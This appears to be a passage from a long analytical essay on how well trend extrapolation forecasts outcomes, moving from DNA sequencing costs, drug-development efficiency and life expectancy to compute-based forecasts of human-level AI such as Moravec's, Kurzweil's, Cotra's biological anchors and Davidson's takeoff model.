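McAuley's forecast seems to extrapolate from the years when the cost fell quickly. A straight line on a logarithmic plot through the costs of October 2007 and October 2011 reaches one cent in late 2019. But the slowdown was already visible in the data when McAuley spoke in June 2014, as the cost had fallen by only 17% in the two years to that April.

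The biologist Rob Carlson had been more careful. Journalists called his graphs of progress in biotechnology "Carlson curves", but in *"Carlson Curves" and Synthetic Biology* (2005) he denied that they were a quantitative prediction or that biology would have its own Moore's law. Costs then fell much faster than the earlier trend for four years and more slowly than that trend for the next ten.

Error bars would have helped only after the break. In October 2007, a forecaster using NHGRI's figures had six yearly changes, with a drift of −0.43 and a volatility of 0.18. The formula from the section on fitting trends gives a 5.6-fold fall over the next four years, with one standard deviation equal to a factor of 1.6. The actual fall was 920-fold, 11 standard deviations from the forecast. The one clue was that the volatility was only about half of what Farmer and Lafond found to be typical for a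 cost falling that fast. But even with the typical volatility, the outcome would have been more than five standard deviations from the forecast.

Farmer and Lafond's own estimates for DNA sequencing include the break. From 13 years of data, or 12 yearly changes, they found a drift of −0.84 and a volatility of 0.83. The central forecast for ten years is a fall of e^8.4, or about 4,400-fold, and the standard deviation in logs is

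0.83 × √(10 + 100/12) = 3.55

which is a factor of 35. The chance is about two in three that the fall will be between 130-fold and 160,000-fold. With the correction for a small sample, the 95% interval runs from about 2-fold to 11 million-fold. If shocks also carry over from year to year, the interval includes a sevenfold rise in cost.

NHGRI's figure fell tenfold between January 2013 and May 2022, which is inside the 95% interval but far from the central forecast. The interval was so wide that it was very likely to contain the outcome but was little help in making decisions. The formula treated one change of technology as if similar shocks might occur every year. Separate forecasts with and without another new method would have been more useful.

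Prices have continued to fall. Illumina put the price of a genome at around $200 in 2025, and Ultima Genomics (2026) announced a $60 genome in October 2026. Extrapolating the 2011 to 2022 trend gives about $190 for that month.

### Eroom's law

"Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency", a 2012 paper by the analyst Jack Scannell and three colleagues, found that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950 (summarised in Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2*). Scannell and his colleagues named this trend Eroom's law, after "Moore" spelled backwards. At that rate, the research cost of a drug rises about a hundredfold in sixty years.

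They proposed four main causes:

- **The "better than the Beatles" problem.** A new drug has to improve on the best existing ones, many of which are now cheap. Songwriters would face the same difficulty if every new song had to be better than the Beatles and old recordings cost nothing.
- **The "cautious regulator" problem.** Each safety scandal leads regulators to demand more evidence, and they seldom relax the rules afterwards.
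- **The "throw money at it" tendency.** Companies added staff and projects in order to be first to market, and went on doing so as returns fell.
- **The "basic research–brute force" bias.** Companies overestimated how much molecular biology and the automated testing of huge numbers of compounds would improve the odds of success in patients.

Scannell and his colleagues proposed these causes for others to test and did not measure how much each one contributed. The first two explain why the task became harder. The fourth is the most useful to a forecaster because it explains how a company can make every laboratory step cheaper and still find fewer drugs.

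Suppose a company scores N compounds with a laboratory test and develops the one with the highest score. If scores and benefits to patients both follow a normal distribution, the expected benefit of the chosen compound is

ρ × M(N)

where ρ is the correlation between the test score and the benefit to patients, and M(N) is the expected highest score among N compounds. Both the benefit and M(N) are in standard deviations above the average. M is about 3.2 for 1,000 compounds and 4.4 for 100,000. With a ρ of 0.5, the best of 1,000 compounds has an expected benefit of 1.6. If ρ falls to 0.37, the company must test 100,000 compounds to do equally well. A modest loss of quality in the test cancels a hundredfold gain in quantity.

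Scannell and Jim Bosley reached a similar result in 2016 with a more detailed model. The National Academies' *A Conversation with Dr. Jack Scannell, CEO of Etheros Pharmaceuticals Corp* describes the predictive power of laboratory screens and disease models as perhaps the major bottleneck in drug research. Such a bottleneck would explain why cheaper sequencing and screening helped so little, though few companies have measured the predictive power (ρ) of the tests they use.

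The decline seems to have stopped around the time Scannell and his colleagues described it. The US Congressional Budget Office's *Research and Development in the Pharmaceutical Industry* reports that regulators approved 60% more new drugs in 2010–2019 than in the previous decade. With that many approvals, spending would have had to more than triple between the two decades for drugs per dollar to keep halving every nine years. Instead, it rose from about $50 billion a year in the late 2000s to $83 billion in 2019. Scannell now describes a modest improvement since about 2010.

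A forecast that extended Eroom's law in 2012 would therefore have been too pessimistic, despite being based on sixty years of data. It is less clear how much medicine has improved. A larger share of recent drugs treat rare diseases or particular cancers, for which companies can often run smaller trials. A count of approvals also gives a minor drug the same weight as a cure. Output per dollar remains far below its level in the 1950s.

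### What genomic medicine promised

In 2001 Francis Collins, then director of NHGRI, and the geneticist Victor McKusick published forecasts in *JAMA*. They expected that by 2010 predictive genetic tests would be available for as many as a dozen common conditions, letting people reduce their risks. They expected that by 2020 there would be drugs designed from genetic knowledge for diabetes, high blood pressure and other common diseases, as well as cancer treatments aimed at the molecular features of each tumour.

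Companies were selling genetic risk tests before 2010, so the first forecast came true if it only required the tests to be available. Few doctors used them to guide treatment, because most common diseases depend on many genes with small effects. The cancer forecast was the most accurate, since doctors now choose many cancer drugs based on mutations in the tumour. In 2020, treatment for diabetes and high blood pressure still relied mainly on drugs developed with little use of genome research.

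In NHGRI's 2004 announcement, Collins said that cheaper sequencing would "eventually" revolutionise medicine, a prediction that can't be proved wrong because it has no date. Participants in the 2002 workshop expected sequencing to be widely used in healthcare in 20 to 30 years, so their forecast can't be judged wrong until 2032.

Business Insider's 2014 article also predicted that a blood test would soon replace invasive tests of the fluid around a fetus. Laboratories had begun selling such a test in 2011, and it has since replaced many invasive tests as a first step. McAuley also predicted that blood tests would replace mammograms and colonoscopies, but both remain standard.

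Both forecasts relied on cheap sequencing, but they differed in what else they required. To screen for Down's syndrome, a laboratory counts DNA fragments in the mother's blood and looks for a slight excess from chromosome 21. Doctors already knew what an extra chromosome meant, so the main obstacle was the cost of counting enough fragments. For cancer screening, cheaper sequencing may not be enough, because an early tumour may release almost no DNA. Researchers must also show that finding the tumour earlier saves lives, which takes years of trials.

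### Extrapolating life expectancy

Some forecasters extrapolate outcomes rather than inputs. In *Broken Limits to Life Expectancy* (2002), Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel tracked female life expectancy in whichever country had the highest figure each year since 1840. This record had risen in a nearly straight line, by about three months per year, from 45 years in Sweden to almost 85 in Japan. Experts had repeatedly published limits to life expectancy, which the record had passed an average of five years after publication. If the trend continued, the record would reach 100 in about 2060.

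S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues disagreed. In 1990 they had argued that average life expectancy for men and women together was unlikely to exceed 85 without a way to slow ageing itself. In 2005 they warned that obesity could stop or reverse the rise in life expectancy in the United States.

Oeppen and Vaupel's trend implies a record female life expectancy of about 90.4 years for 2024. Women's life expectancy that year was 87.1 in Japan and about a year higher in Hong Kong. The slowdown began before the Covid pandemic. Japanese women's life expectancy rose by 0.20 years per year between 2000 and 2009, but by only 0.10 between 2009 and 2019. In 2024, Olshansky and colleagues reported a similar slowdown since 1990 across the longest-lived populations.

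Their ceiling of 85 years has lasted far longer than most proposed limits on life expectancy. Japan's life expectancy for men and women combined is still about 84, and Hong Kong's is only slightly above 85. Their forecast for the United States was less accurate. American life expectancy fell from 78.9 in 2014 to 76.4 in 2021, mainly because of drug overdoses and Covid, and recovered to 79.0 by 2024. The forecast was right about the direction for a few years, but obesity played a smaller part than predicted.

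The straight-line rise in life expectancy was hard to sustain because an adult's risk of dying roughly doubles with every seven or eight years of age. Halving the death rate at every age therefore adds only seven or eight years of life. To gain three months a year, a country must halve its death rates about every thirty years. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, saving children gave much larger gains, because each child saved had decades to live. Eliminating all deaths from cancer would now add only about three years to life expectancy in a rich country, since the survivors would soon face other diseases of old age.

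### Finding the step that limits the result

A forecaster can start by asking how much the outcome would improve if the input were free. If an input makes up a share s of the total cost and becomes k times cheaper, the whole becomes cheaper by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

In August 2026, Human Longevity (2026) began selling clinical-grade genome sequencing to the public for $599. If the sequencing costs the company about $60, then s, its share of the total cost, is about 0.1. Making sequencing a hundred times cheaper would then cut the total cost by only about 10%. NHGRI leaves interpretation out of its cost series, and Front Line Genomics' *The $100 Genome* (2024) warns that the costs of labour, data management and analysis need not fall with sequencing costs.

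The same formula applies to time. Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid virus in January 2020, and Moderna settled the design of its vaccine within about two days. American regulators authorised the vaccine 11 months later. Designing it instantly would have saved only about two days, because testing and manufacturing took almost all the remaining time. Without cheap sequencing and earlier vaccine research, though, design could have taken much longer, and it might then have been the step most worth speeding up.

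These calculations overlook a problem in drug screening, where a cheap, fast step can still produce poor results. Past cost declines are therefore a useful check. Sequencing costs fell 920-fold in four years. Prenatal screening changed almost immediately, but the number of drugs developed per dollar improved only modestly over the following decade. A forecaster who expects the next tenfold fall to transform drug discovery should be able to explain what has changed since the earlier decline.

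Weak results so far may mean that the benefits are late. Laura McNamee, Michael Walsh and Fred Ledley found that, for drugs approved between 2010 and 2014, a median of 36 years passed between the start of sustained research on a drug's target and the drug's approval. Cleary, Jackson and Ledley (2021) extended this work to 356 drugs approved from 2010 to 2019. If the same delay applies to targets first studied after the 2001 draft of the human genome, a typical drug would be approved in the late 2030s.

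That date applies only if a target succeeds, because the 36-year median includes only targets that led to an approved drug. The median doesn't show how many targets will lead to one.

Progress at intermediate steps is better evidence of coming benefits than falling costs are. Eric Minikel and colleagues found in 2024 that drug programmes with support from human genetics were 2.6 times as likely to succeed in clinical development as those without it. Some genetic discoveries have already led to treatments. In 2007 and 2008 geneticists linked a gene called BCL11A to a form of haemoglobin that protects people with sickle cell disease, and in late 2023 regulators approved a treatment that edits the gene's control region. That took about 16 years, partly because the editing method did not exist until 2012. A forecaster in 2008 who knew the future price of sequencing could not have predicted when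 the treatment would arrive, because it also depended on a method that had not been invented.

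## Dating human-level AI from computing power

Most forecasts that date human-level AI from a trend follow the same procedure. The forecaster estimates how much computing power human-level AI requires, projects how much will be available each year, and reads off the date when the second figure reaches the first. If available computing power grows by a factor of g every year,

years until the crossing = log(required / available) / log(g)

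If human-level AI requires a million times the computing power now available, that much will be available in about twenty years if computing power doubles every year, or about ten years if it quadruples every year.

The projection of computing power and the estimate of how much human-level AI requires need separate scores. Anyone can check the projection against measurements as the years pass, but the requirement can't be checked until human-level AI exists.

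### Estimates from the speed of the brain

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) made one of the most explicit early estimates of the computing power needed for human-level AI. He started with the retina, which detects about a million edges and movements in an image ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer would need a billion instructions a second to match the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the brain would take 100 trillion instructions a second.

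Moravec chose to scale up from the retina to the whole brain by volume. By his own figures, the brain has only about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and scaling by neurons gives 1 trillion instructions a second. If computing power doubles every two years, scaling by volume instead of neurons makes the predicted date 13 years later. Moravec offered the chess computer Deep Blue as a check. It had roughly matched the world champion Garry Kasparov with the equivalent of 3 trillion instructions a second, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for a whole brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

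Moravec expected supercomputers to pass the brain's speed within about a decade, but thought nobody would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person. He thought human-level machines would make economic sense only when the computers they needed cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s. Ray Kurzweil used the same method with a much higher estimate of the brain's speed. The table compares their forecasts for a $1,000 computer with the graphics cards from the section on computing. The 2025 card cost $1,999, which is close to $1,000 in 1998 dollars.

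| Forecast | Brain's speed (operations a second) | When $1,000 would buy it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10 trillion | About 2030 | Reached by about 2018 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 100 trillion | 2020s | Reached in about 2025 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 20 quadrillion | 2019 | About 1/200 of it in 2025 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10 quadrillion | About 2020 | About 1/100 of it in 2025 |

Moravec's hardware forecasts did well, though a graphics card's peak speed overstates its real performance. Kurzweil's forecast for 2009 was close, but his 2019 figure required computing per dollar to double every eight months after 2009. He expected "doubly exponential" growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising, but the rate fell. At the pace since 2009, $1,000 will buy 20 quadrillion operations a second in the 2040s.

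Kurzweil nevertheless dated human-level AI to 2029. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, used similar reasoning and predicted the late 2020s. As of late 2026, AI systems match or beat experts at some kinds of mental work but fail at too many others to count as human-level, so both forecasts could still prove right.

Moravec's dates are harder to determine. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Moravec's 1988 book predicted human-level AI for 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. But the 1988 book gave one date for a supercomputer as fast as a brain and a later one for a personal computer. Counting it as a failed forecast for 2010 assumes that human-level AI would arrive with the first fast enough machine. Supercomputers passed both of Moravec's estimates of the brain's speed by 2010, but human-level AI did not follow.

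Companies now train AI systems on many thousands of chips at once, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars, which Moravec thought nobody would do. If human-level AI arrives by 2029, it won't be because brain-speed computers became cheap enough for a household. Moravec did foresee that a factory might train robots on supercomputers 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own brains. Such a machine would perform about 10^24 operations in a hundred days. OpenAI used roughly thirty times that to train GPT-4, which was not human-level AI, so Moravec's figures imply too low a requirement, at least with the methods of the time.

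*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* calls this method's track record surprisingly good, because the forecasts hold up well against what contemporaries would probably have said. That may be true of the dates. But Kurzweil's hardware forecast, one of the two inputs to his date, was wrong by a factor of about 200, so the date would be weak evidence for the method even if it came true.

### Cotra's biological anchors

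In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report that became the best-known forecast of this kind. Cotra asked when an AI project could afford to train a "transformative model", one whose impact on the world would be at least as profound as that of the Industrial Revolution. The requirement was therefore an amount of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, whereas Moravec had estimated the speed needed to run a mind.

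In her report, Cotra treated the brain as proof that a certain amount of computation can produce general intelligence. Nobody knows which computation to count, so she used six estimates, called biological anchors, and gave each a weight. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, gives a full account of the report.

| Anchor | What it counts | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
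| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Training a brain-sized network on tasks with feedback within minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | The same network as for the short horizon, with feedback after minutes to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same network, with feedback after days to decades | 10^37 | 20% |
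| Evolution | All the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

Parameters are the numbers in a neural network that are adjusted during training. The remaining 10% covered the possibility that all six estimates were much too low. All the figures assume 2020 algorithms.

The three horizon anchors carried most of the weight. They come from multiplying three quantities:

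training compute = F × H × D

F is the computation the model performs while taking in as much data as a person does in one second. H is the horizon length, roughly how many seconds of data it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. D is the number of such trials that training needs, which rises with the size of the model. Cotra estimated that the brain performs about 10^15 FLOP a second. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* explains that Cotra assumed a transformative model would have to be ten times the size of a brain, so F is 10^16. With a horizon of about eight hours, or 3 × 10^4 seconds, and 2 × 10^13 trials, the product is 6 × 10^33. That is within a factor of five of the medium-horizon median, which also reflects uncertainty about each input.

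Cotra considered the horizon length the largest source of uncertainty, since it could be anywhere from one second to a billion seconds. Writing a scientific paper takes months, and a model that had to write millions of whole papers to learn would need an enormous amount of compute. But Karnofsky points out that a model might practise a short step, such as writing the next good sentence of an essay, and then complete the long task by repeating that step. The amount of compute required depends on how many important tasks people can break down this way.

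The other half of the forecast projected how much compute a project could afford. From 2025 onwards, Cotra made four assumptions:

- The largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025, and a dollar buys 4 × 10^17 FLOP.
- Spending on the largest run doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's GDP.
- The price of computation halves every 2.5 years and levels off after a millionfold fall.
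- Algorithmic progress halves the compute needed for a given result every two to three years, up to a limit that differs between anchors.

The median follows from these assumptions. By 2050 the price of computation would have halved ten times, so a dollar would buy about 4 × 10^20 FLOP. Spending would have reached its cap in the early 2040s and would be roughly $500 billion, enough for 2 × 10^32 FLOP. Over those thirty years, better algorithms would have halved the computation required every three years, making this equivalent to about 2 × 10^35 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Half of the total weight on the anchors lies below about 10^35 FLOP.

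The full calculation gave a probability of about 8% for transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (August 2022), Cotra recalled the original estimates as about 15% by 2036 and a median of about 2050. By then Cotra's own median had moved to 2040.

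Cotra's forecast, unlike most of the older ones in the section on scoring, can be compared with a baseline. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute compared her inputs with forecasts from a 2022 tournament. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier contests. With the superforecasters' figures for prices, spending and algorithms, Cotra's model gives only a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. Data from 2023 had already shown that some of the tournament's inputs were wrong, although its participants had two more years of evidence than Cotra. Her forecast was too slow by today's expectations, but the superforecasters' inputs would have made it even slower.

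### Davidson's feedback loops

Cotra's projections of spending and algorithmic progress did not depend on what AI could do. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, included this effect in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023). In his model, investors spend more as human-level AI gets closer, and AI systems take over part of the research that improves chips and algorithms.

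The model tracks effective compute, which Open Philanthropy defines as physical compute multiplied by software quality. If better algorithms let a company train the same system with a tenth of the compute, each FLOP counts as ten. Davidson's best guess was that training AI that can do all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI that can do 20% of them, weighted by economic value. AI counts as able to do a task if companies could profitably adapt it to the work within a year.

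The feedback depends on how much research improves software efficiency. In the model, each doubling of software research effort produces 1.25 doublings of efficiency. Once AI systems do nearly all the research, doubling efficiency also roughly doubles research effort, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. That effort then produces more than another doubling of efficiency, so progress accelerates. The feedback has little effect while people still do most of the research.

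Davidson estimated that human-level AI would require 10^36 FLOP using 2022 algorithms, a figure based mostly on Cotra's anchors. The model's central date was 2040, or 2043 in some accounts, roughly a decade before Cotra's. In the model, growth continues at its ordinary rate for nearly all of the time before that date, so the date still depends mainly on that rate.

### The error in the growth rate

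In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, published in 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander asks why a forecast that got so much right produced a date that now looks twenty years too late. The answer he gives is that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, so a requirement of 10^35 was twelve orders of magnitude away. At the two rates, covering that distance takes

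12 / log₁₀(3.6) = 22 years

12 / log₁₀(10.7) = 12 years

The explanation is right about the direction of the error, but the figure of 3.6 seems to be a slip. Cotra's assumptions imply annual growth of 1.41-fold from spending, 1.32-fold from cheaper computation and about 1.32-fold from algorithms, or about 2.5-fold combined. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (Crox, 2025) also gives 2.5-fold for Davidson's model. Epoch AI's data show 3.6-fold growth for physical compute alone.

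| Growth per year | Cotra, from 2025 | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Physical training compute | 1.9-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 2.5-fold | 10.7-fold |

At 2.5-fold growth a year, an increase of twelve orders of magnitude takes 30 years. Counting from 2020, that gives 2050, Cotra's actual median. The mistake therefore shifted the forecast by 18 years, not ten. Crox estimates the observed growth at about 12-fold a year, which shortens the 12 years to 11.

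By this table, algorithmic progress accounts for a little over half of the gap. Correcting it alone moves the crossing from 2050 to 2036, and correcting physical compute alone moves it to about 2038. But Cotra expected spending to grow quickly until 2025 and only then slow to a doubling every two years, and that slower period has barely begun. Cotra guessed that the largest unreleased training run of 2020 had used two to eight times as much compute as DeepMind's AlphaStar, which took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Reaching the 4 × 10^26 FLOP assumed for 2025 from there requires 3.3-fold to 4.3-fold growth a year, and the 3.6-fold growth in Epoch AI's data lies within that range. The forecast of physical compute was therefore accurate for the first five years, and algorithmic progress explains almost all of the error.

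Cotra acknowledged that she had spent little time on the forecast of algorithmic progress, less than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They retrained six image classifiers, programs that recognise what a picture shows, and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012. By 2019 the best one needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months.

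Cotra then lengthened the halving time to between two and three years. Researchers can optimise directly for a narrow, well-defined test such as image classification, she reasoned, but they could not yet test progress towards a transformative model. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and motor control. The argument was sensible, but progress turned out to be faster in large language models, which now lead the field, than in image classification. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet was an easy task for which researchers had already found the best ways to reduce computation, while the hardest tasks left much more room for improvement.

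The adjustment moved the forecast date less than the choice of data did. A halving every 16 months is an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. At that rate, and with Cotra's other assumptions, effective compute grows about 3.1-fold a year and the crossing comes in 2044, still 12 years later than with Epoch AI's figures. Hernandez and Brown's study did contain a warning, since it also found faster progress in some language and game-playing systems, as a comment on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* notes.

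The rate of algorithmic progress is still uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, collects three estimates ranging from about three-fold to four-fold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* forecasts that the compute needed to match an existing capability will fall about 20-fold over the next year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls "algorithmic progress" something of a misnomer, because part of the gain comes from better training data. A forecaster who treats 3.0 as a precisely measured rate is repeating part of Cotra's mistake.

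### Objections to the method

Several critics questioned the report before its growth forecast had visibly failed. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, argued in 2022 that the model was overconfident because it used fixed values for the price of computation and the rate of algorithmic progress. He also expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did. The first criticism would have been useful even to someone who didn't know the right rate. If algorithmic progress could be anywhere from 1.2-fold to 4-fold a year, and Cotra's other assumptions hold, the twelve orders of magnitude take between 14 and 34 years. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to the early dates that many forecasters now expect.

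The error formula from the section on fitting trends leads to the same conclusion. For a thirty-year forecast based on seven yearly changes, it implies that about 80% of the error variance comes from uncertainty about the growth rate. Cotra used seven years of data on image classifiers to forecast a different kind of AI.

The blogger Nostalgebraist called the report an elaborate wrapper around the assumption that Moore's law continues. If computing power keeps growing, it will eventually pass any requirement, even the evolution anchor. This description is only partly fair, since cheaper computation supplied about a third of the model's yearly growth in computing power, measured in orders of magnitude. It supplies even less of the actual growth. Crox puts the yearly improvement in hardware per dollar at 35–60%, an eighth to a fifth of the total.

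Nostalgebraist also complained that the forecast of algorithmic progress relied on a single paper about image classifiers, and argued more broadly that a model with many parts may depend on one or two guesses. Alexander concedes the point. He adds that a formal sensitivity analysis, which varies each input to see how much the result changes, might have identified the crucial input.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, rejected the whole approach. He saw no reason to think that the amount of computation used by evolution or a brain indicates how much a machine that works differently would need. He also expected researchers to find new methods that would make the comparison irrelevant. He argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, someone would probably discover better ones first, so human-level AI was likely to arrive sooner than Cotra's median.

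Alexander replies that no such change of method has occurred, and that progress since 2020 has come mainly from larger data centres and steady gains in efficiency, as Cotra assumed. He accepts that Yudkowsky was right to expect an earlier date, but attributes this to existing methods improving faster than either Yudkowsky or Cotra expected. He sees one notable break, in about 2024, when companies began training models to reason at length before answering, but considers it too small to matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude.

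Critics of this defence think the break was the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. Each earlier generation of OpenAI's GPT models used about a hundred times as much training compute as the one before, whereas GPT-5 used only a few times as much as GPT-4 and was far more capable. Defenders of Cotra answer that reasoning at length soon takes a lot of compute, so it provides a one-off gain and not a new trend. The disagreement is partly about what counts as algorithmic progress. If it includes every improvement that training compute does not explain, no new method can count against the framework, which makes the framework less informative about the future.

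David Roodman, who reviewed the draft in April 2020, mainly criticised its ecumenical approach to the anchors, according to *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*. Alexander answers this sort of criticism by saying that the extreme anchors cancel out, so dropping them hardly changes the date. The arithmetic is correct, but if the extreme requirements of 10^28 and 10^41 are unreliable, an unchanged average does not make the middle anchors reliable, since they use the same estimates of the brain's computation.

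A commenter at Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure had set a respectable date in advance, and that Cotra would have offset a higher estimate of algorithmic progress by changing another input. Alexander replied that Cotra had little freedom, since only one suitable study existed. The commenter pointed out that Cotra's 2022 update shortened the forecast through about five changes, none of which was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. These changes show that other defensible choices were available in 2020, but not that social pressure determined the choices Cotra made. A better-documented cause of the forecast date is that Cotra deliberately lengthened the halving time, a choice explained in the report, which invited readers to change it.

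### Whether agreement with today's forecasts is a test

Alexander's main defence of the method is that it works with the right inputs. He writes that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 for human-level AI when recalculated with Epoch AI's numbers, and that this matches current expectations. Crox's own account of the recalculation is less favourable to the biological anchors.

| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
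|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Epoch AI's growth rates | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Better growth data alone moves the date only to late 2034. To reach 2030 or earlier, Crox also cut the requirement from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32, a factor of 5,000. Crox based the new figure on existing AI systems rather than the brain, estimating that the best systems of late 2024 had used the equivalent of about 10^27 FLOP and could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Davidson's model has a gap of six orders of magnitude between 1% and 100% automation, so going from 2.5% to 100% requires a little over five orders of magnitude more computing power. Crox acknowledges that the 2.5% is hard to ground in evidence and considers anything from 1% to 10% reasonable. The 2030 date that Alexander cites is Crox's mean across three scenarios, which reach full automation in 2026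 (aggressive), 2027 or 2028 (central), and 2035 (conservative).

Current expectations are not independent of the method either. Crox's forecast is a version of Davidson's model, which took its estimate of the required computing power from Cotra's. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* also follows these models in projecting computing power, although it now sets the requirement by extrapolating AI systems' performance on test tasks. Because these forecasts share so much structure, agreement between them mainly shows that their makers entered similar numbers. The forecasts have to be tested against outcomes, and the only outcomes so far concern growth.

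Alexander rules out the anchor with a horizon of seconds because AI systems can now complete tasks that take people hours. But the horizon in Cotra's formula is how long it takes during training to tell whether a change to the model helped, not the length of the tasks the finished model can do. Language models learn much of what they know by predicting the next word, which has a very short horizon. Their success at tasks lasting hours supports Karnofsky's point that short steps can add up to long tasks, which slightly favours the lower computing requirements.

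Effective compute has probably already passed the lifetime anchor. Crox's figure of 10^27 FLOP for late 2024 assumes 2022 algorithms. If algorithms improved 3-fold a year from 2020 to 2022, that is equivalent to about 10^28 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is the anchor's median. Human-level AI did not arrive at that point, but Cotra had given the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5%, so its failure is little evidence against the other anchors.

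The next table shows how much the unknown requirement matters at the two growth rates, starting from 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and with no limits on growth.

| Anchor | Requirement (FLOP) | Reached at 2.5-fold a year | Reached at 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 2033 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 10^32 | 2043 | 2029 |
| Genome | 10^33 | 2045 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 2049 | 2031 |
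| Long horizon | 10^37 | 2055 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 2065 | 2037 |

The faster computing power grows, the less the forecast date depends on the estimated requirement. In Cotra's original formula, for example, training data rose with the 0.8th power of the model's size, but a 2022 DeepMind study found that it should rise in direct proportion. For a model a thousand times larger than those in the original data, the correction means four times as much data. That delays the crossing by a year and a half at the slower growth rate and by about seven months at the faster one. Even the gap of thirteen orders of magnitude between the lifetime and evolution anchors takes only 12 years to cover at the faster rate, compared with 32 at the slower.

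Cotra's framework probably seems to work so well with the new growth rates because almost any requirement between 10^32 and 10^37 FLOP now gives a date between 2029 and 2034, close to what many forecasters expect. The agreement therefore hardly favours one anchor over another. Karnofsky argues in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the anchors are useful for setting rough limits on the date. At the faster rate those limits are close together, but only if growth continues until the requirement is met. Crox expects energy to start constraining training runs at around 10^29 physical FLOP, a level that growth of 3.6-fold a year would reach in about 2031. If growth falls back to 2.5-fold a year before then, the choice of anchor will again change the date by decades.

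## Checking whether AI training can keep its pace

The dates in the last section assume that the computing power used for AI training keeps growing at a constant rate. One claim about this rate is old enough to check. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. Doubling every two years would have increased it only sevenfold. OpenAI did not promise that the trend would last, but advised people to prepare for systems far beyond those of the time as long as the trend continued.

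### A trend that nobody could pay for

Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, estimated what it would cost to stay on the trend. At the rental price of Google's AI chips, a petaFLOPS-day (about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP) cost about $450. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaFLOPS-days, which would have cost $1.65 million by this deliberately low estimate. On the trend, a model at the end of 2021 would need a million petaFLOPS-days and cost more than $450 million. They then calculated when a single training run would cost as much as famously expensive projects.

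| Comparison | Cost | Date on the trend |
|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility, a fusion laboratory | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| Search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| A year of Apollo, as a share of today's economy | $450 billion | October 2024 |
| Everything the United States produces in a year | US GDP | June 2026 |

Even if the price of computation halved every two years, the last date would be only 11 months later, because a 3.4-month doubling time means 11.5-fold growth a year. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, and perhaps already had.

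They were right, and their own figures showed the break, with GPT-3 using less than a fifth of the compute that the trend implied for its release date. The next table continues the comparison with Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4 and xAI's Grok 4. The last estimate, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, is speculative and comes from *Over eight months of progress in two*.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | OpenAI's trend for that date | Trend too high by |
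|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 5 times |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 80 times |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 4.8 × 10^29 | 1,000 times |
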